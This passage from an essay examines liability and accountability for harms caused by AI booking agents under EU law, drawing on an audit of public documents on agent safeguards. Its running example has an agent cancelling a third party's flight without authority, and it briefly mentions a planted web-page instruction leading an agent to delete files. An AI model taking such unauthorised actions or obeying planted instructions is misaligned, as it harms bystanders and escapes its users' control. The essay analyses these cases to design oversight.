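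A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. A component maker can also escape liability if the defect came from the design of the larger product. The model provider would presumably argue that the harness, not the model, made the cancellation possible.

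The main limitation is the list of harms that count.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Cancels Ana's flight, which costs her 190 euros | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes her holiday photos from a shared folder | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| Deletes her files for a freelance job | No, because she uses them professionally |
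| Sends her passport details to a stranger | No, though she may have a claim under data protection law |
| Turns off her heating, so that a pipe freezes and floods her flat | Yes |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because only people can claim, not companies |

These limits would exclude most of the known cases from 2025 and 2026. The victims of the intrusions were organisations, and the columnist whose agent bought expensive eggs lost only money. Many of the intrusions also happened during tests, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had not yet placed the product on the market or put it into service.

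Where the directive does apply, it handles long supply chains well. If several companies are liable for the loss of Ana's photos, she can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then try to recover a share from the others. No contract term can reduce what she receives. A liable manufacturer would owe her just as much if a stranger had planted an instruction on a web page that led the agent to delete the photos.

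### Getting hold of the evidence

Suppose Ana sues over the photos. If she requests evidence and presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose what is relevant. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is thousands of lines of tool calls.

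If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if Ana shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The recitals apply the presumption about safety rules to a product that cannot log its operation when the law requires it to. If proving her case is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, Ana only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

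A company could still benefit from keeping no log. The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, and a missing log leads to a presumption of defect only where the law required logging. The AI Act will not require it for most booking agents. A court might respond by finding more readily that the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving its case, but the directive doesn't guarantee this.

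The time limits make some allowance for people who discover harm late. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, even if they never found out.

### The law that the EU withdrew

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the proposal would have strengthened claimants' procedural protection in cases without a contract. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member countries. The European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, records the official withdrawal in October 2025 and notes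 that one of Parliament's committees had called the law premature and unnecessary.

The withdrawal matters most for harms that the product rules exclude. Easier access to evidence could have helped someone like Ana where national law allows claims for financial loss.

The incidents of 2026 have reopened the question. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal, and notes that the debate now includes harm during testing. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split over whether to bring the rules back, and quotes a Green member who argued that nobody praises a phone charger as innovative when it blows up at home. The Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers. It is harder to decide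 who should pay when an agent works as designed and causes no injury, but cancels the wrong flight.

### Who should bear the loss?

The first argument for holding the deployer accountable is that it has power over the agent. The travel company chose to use an agent, decided what it could access and earns money from the agent's work. It also has the best log and is the easiest party for an outsider to find. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a less capable model with narrow permissions and timely checks may be more accountable than a better model without them, and the deployer usually sets at least the permissions. However, a small travel company cannot inspect the model or rewrite the harness, and one serious claim could bankrupt it.

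Providers can correct faults that deployers cannot. If a model tends to guess when it should ask, the fault may harm customers of thousands of companies, and only the provider can fix it for all of them at once. Providers can also spread the cost of compensation through their prices. But the maker of a general-purpose model can't know that a particular customer will let the model cancel other people's flights. If the maker had to pay for the harm from every such decision, it might restrict its customers heavily or monitor them closely.

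Users choose the goal, receive the benefit and know best what they meant. If they could disown any purchase they regretted, sellers would have good reason to refuse agents. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity also treated the user as the one who had accessed the shop. The argument for holding users responsible is convincing when a user gives a bad instruction or ignores a clear warning. It is much weaker when the app shows only a paragraph after the agent has finished, because the user has no chance to prevent the mistake.

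Cheong and colleagues favour sharing responsibility. They cite laws that already divide duties among firms, such as the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, broker-dealers and custodians. They would combine such duties with liability without fault for defined kinds of harm, and would shift the burden of proof to defendants when they hold the evidence. They warn that holding every participant liable could punish companies with little practical control.

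Sharing liability works badly for victims if they must first prove how much each company contributed, since the companies themselves may not know. It would be fairer to let the victim claim the full amount from the deployer, which could then recover money from its suppliers. The deployer has the log and the supply contracts, so it can find out what went wrong more easily than Ana can. But a small deployer might have to pay first for a much larger supplier's fault, and the supplier's terms might prevent it from recovering the money. Lawmakers who chose this approach would need to limit such terms between companies as well as those that affect the victim.

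### What public documents reveal

Deciding who should answer for an action is of limited use if outsiders cannot tell how to stop or challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo examined this in an audit of 63 public documents, including 46 research papers and 17 pieces of technical documentation, governance frameworks and similar texts.

| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
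|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The middle column contains most of the documents that mention human review, rollback or feedback without explaining how it works. Under the coding rules, retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and a model checking its own work did not automatically count as independent validation. A feedback form counted as a clear way to challenge an action only if the document described who would review the complaint. Thirty documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but they rarely gave those people a procedure.

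The audit cannot show how common these safeguards are in working products, because Shi and DiFranzo used a chosen sample of public documents. None of the research papers clearly explained how to complain, which is unsurprising because many describe a method, not a service with customers. The other 17 documents are more relevant and show a similar pattern: nine clearly described monitoring or traces, one described checkpoints, one described a way to challenge an action, and none described recovery. But 17 documents are too few to generalize about the industry.

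### From permission to challenge

Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. The table applies these stages to Ana's cancelled flight.

| Stage | What somebody should be able to establish | Ana's flight |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the action, and which people and bookings it covered | The user asked for a trip to Oslo and did not mention Madeira |
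| Action | Which step changed something | The call that cancelled the booking |
| Trace | What connects the request to the result, and who can read it | The travel company has a log, but Ana cannot read it |
| Checkpoint | Where somebody could have stopped the action | There was no pause before the cancellation |
| Validation | What independent evidence confirmed that the action was right | Nothing compared the cancelled booking with the user's request |
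| Recovery | What somebody can still undo or compensate, and by when | The airline might have restored the seat, but nobody asked it to |
| Contestation | Who can object, how they identify the action and who reviews it | Ana has no reference number and doesn't know whom to contact |

All seven stages have to connect to the same action. The travel company might have a good log, a refund policy and a complaints team, but if its complaint form requires a login, Ana cannot use any of them. Or its approval screen might cover payments but not cancellations. A list of the company's safeguards would not show either gap.

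In this example, permission is the first stage to fail. The agent could cancel Ana's flight through the user's account, but access to an account does not imply authority over every traveller in it. If the harness had required confirmation before changing another passenger's booking, the mistake would probably have gone no further.

Ana needs to know that her flight has been cancelled. Shi and DiFranzo recommend showing affected people only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the responsible organisation and a way to correct it. The airline could send her a short message: "TravelCo's booking agent cancelled your 8 March flight for the account holder. Reference C-118. Contact TravelCo to object." If she had received it on 1 February, she would have had five weeks to get her seat back or find a cheap replacement.

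Most people would not want such a notice each time an agent reads a page that mentions them, and a notice could reveal the user's private plans, such as a surprise trip. Companies may also have no contact details for the people their agents affect. It would therefore make sense to send notices only for actions that change someone's bookings, money, records or access to a service, and to leave the rest of the user's task out of them.

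Without a notice, Ana has to trace the cancellation back through three companies. The airline's records may show that it came through the connector, the connector's supplier may be able to identify the travel company, and the travel company can find the call in its log. Data protection law lets her request her own data, but she must first know which company to ask. If any of the three has deleted its record or refuses to help, she may need a court order, and few people would seek one over 190 euros and what looks like an airline's mistake.
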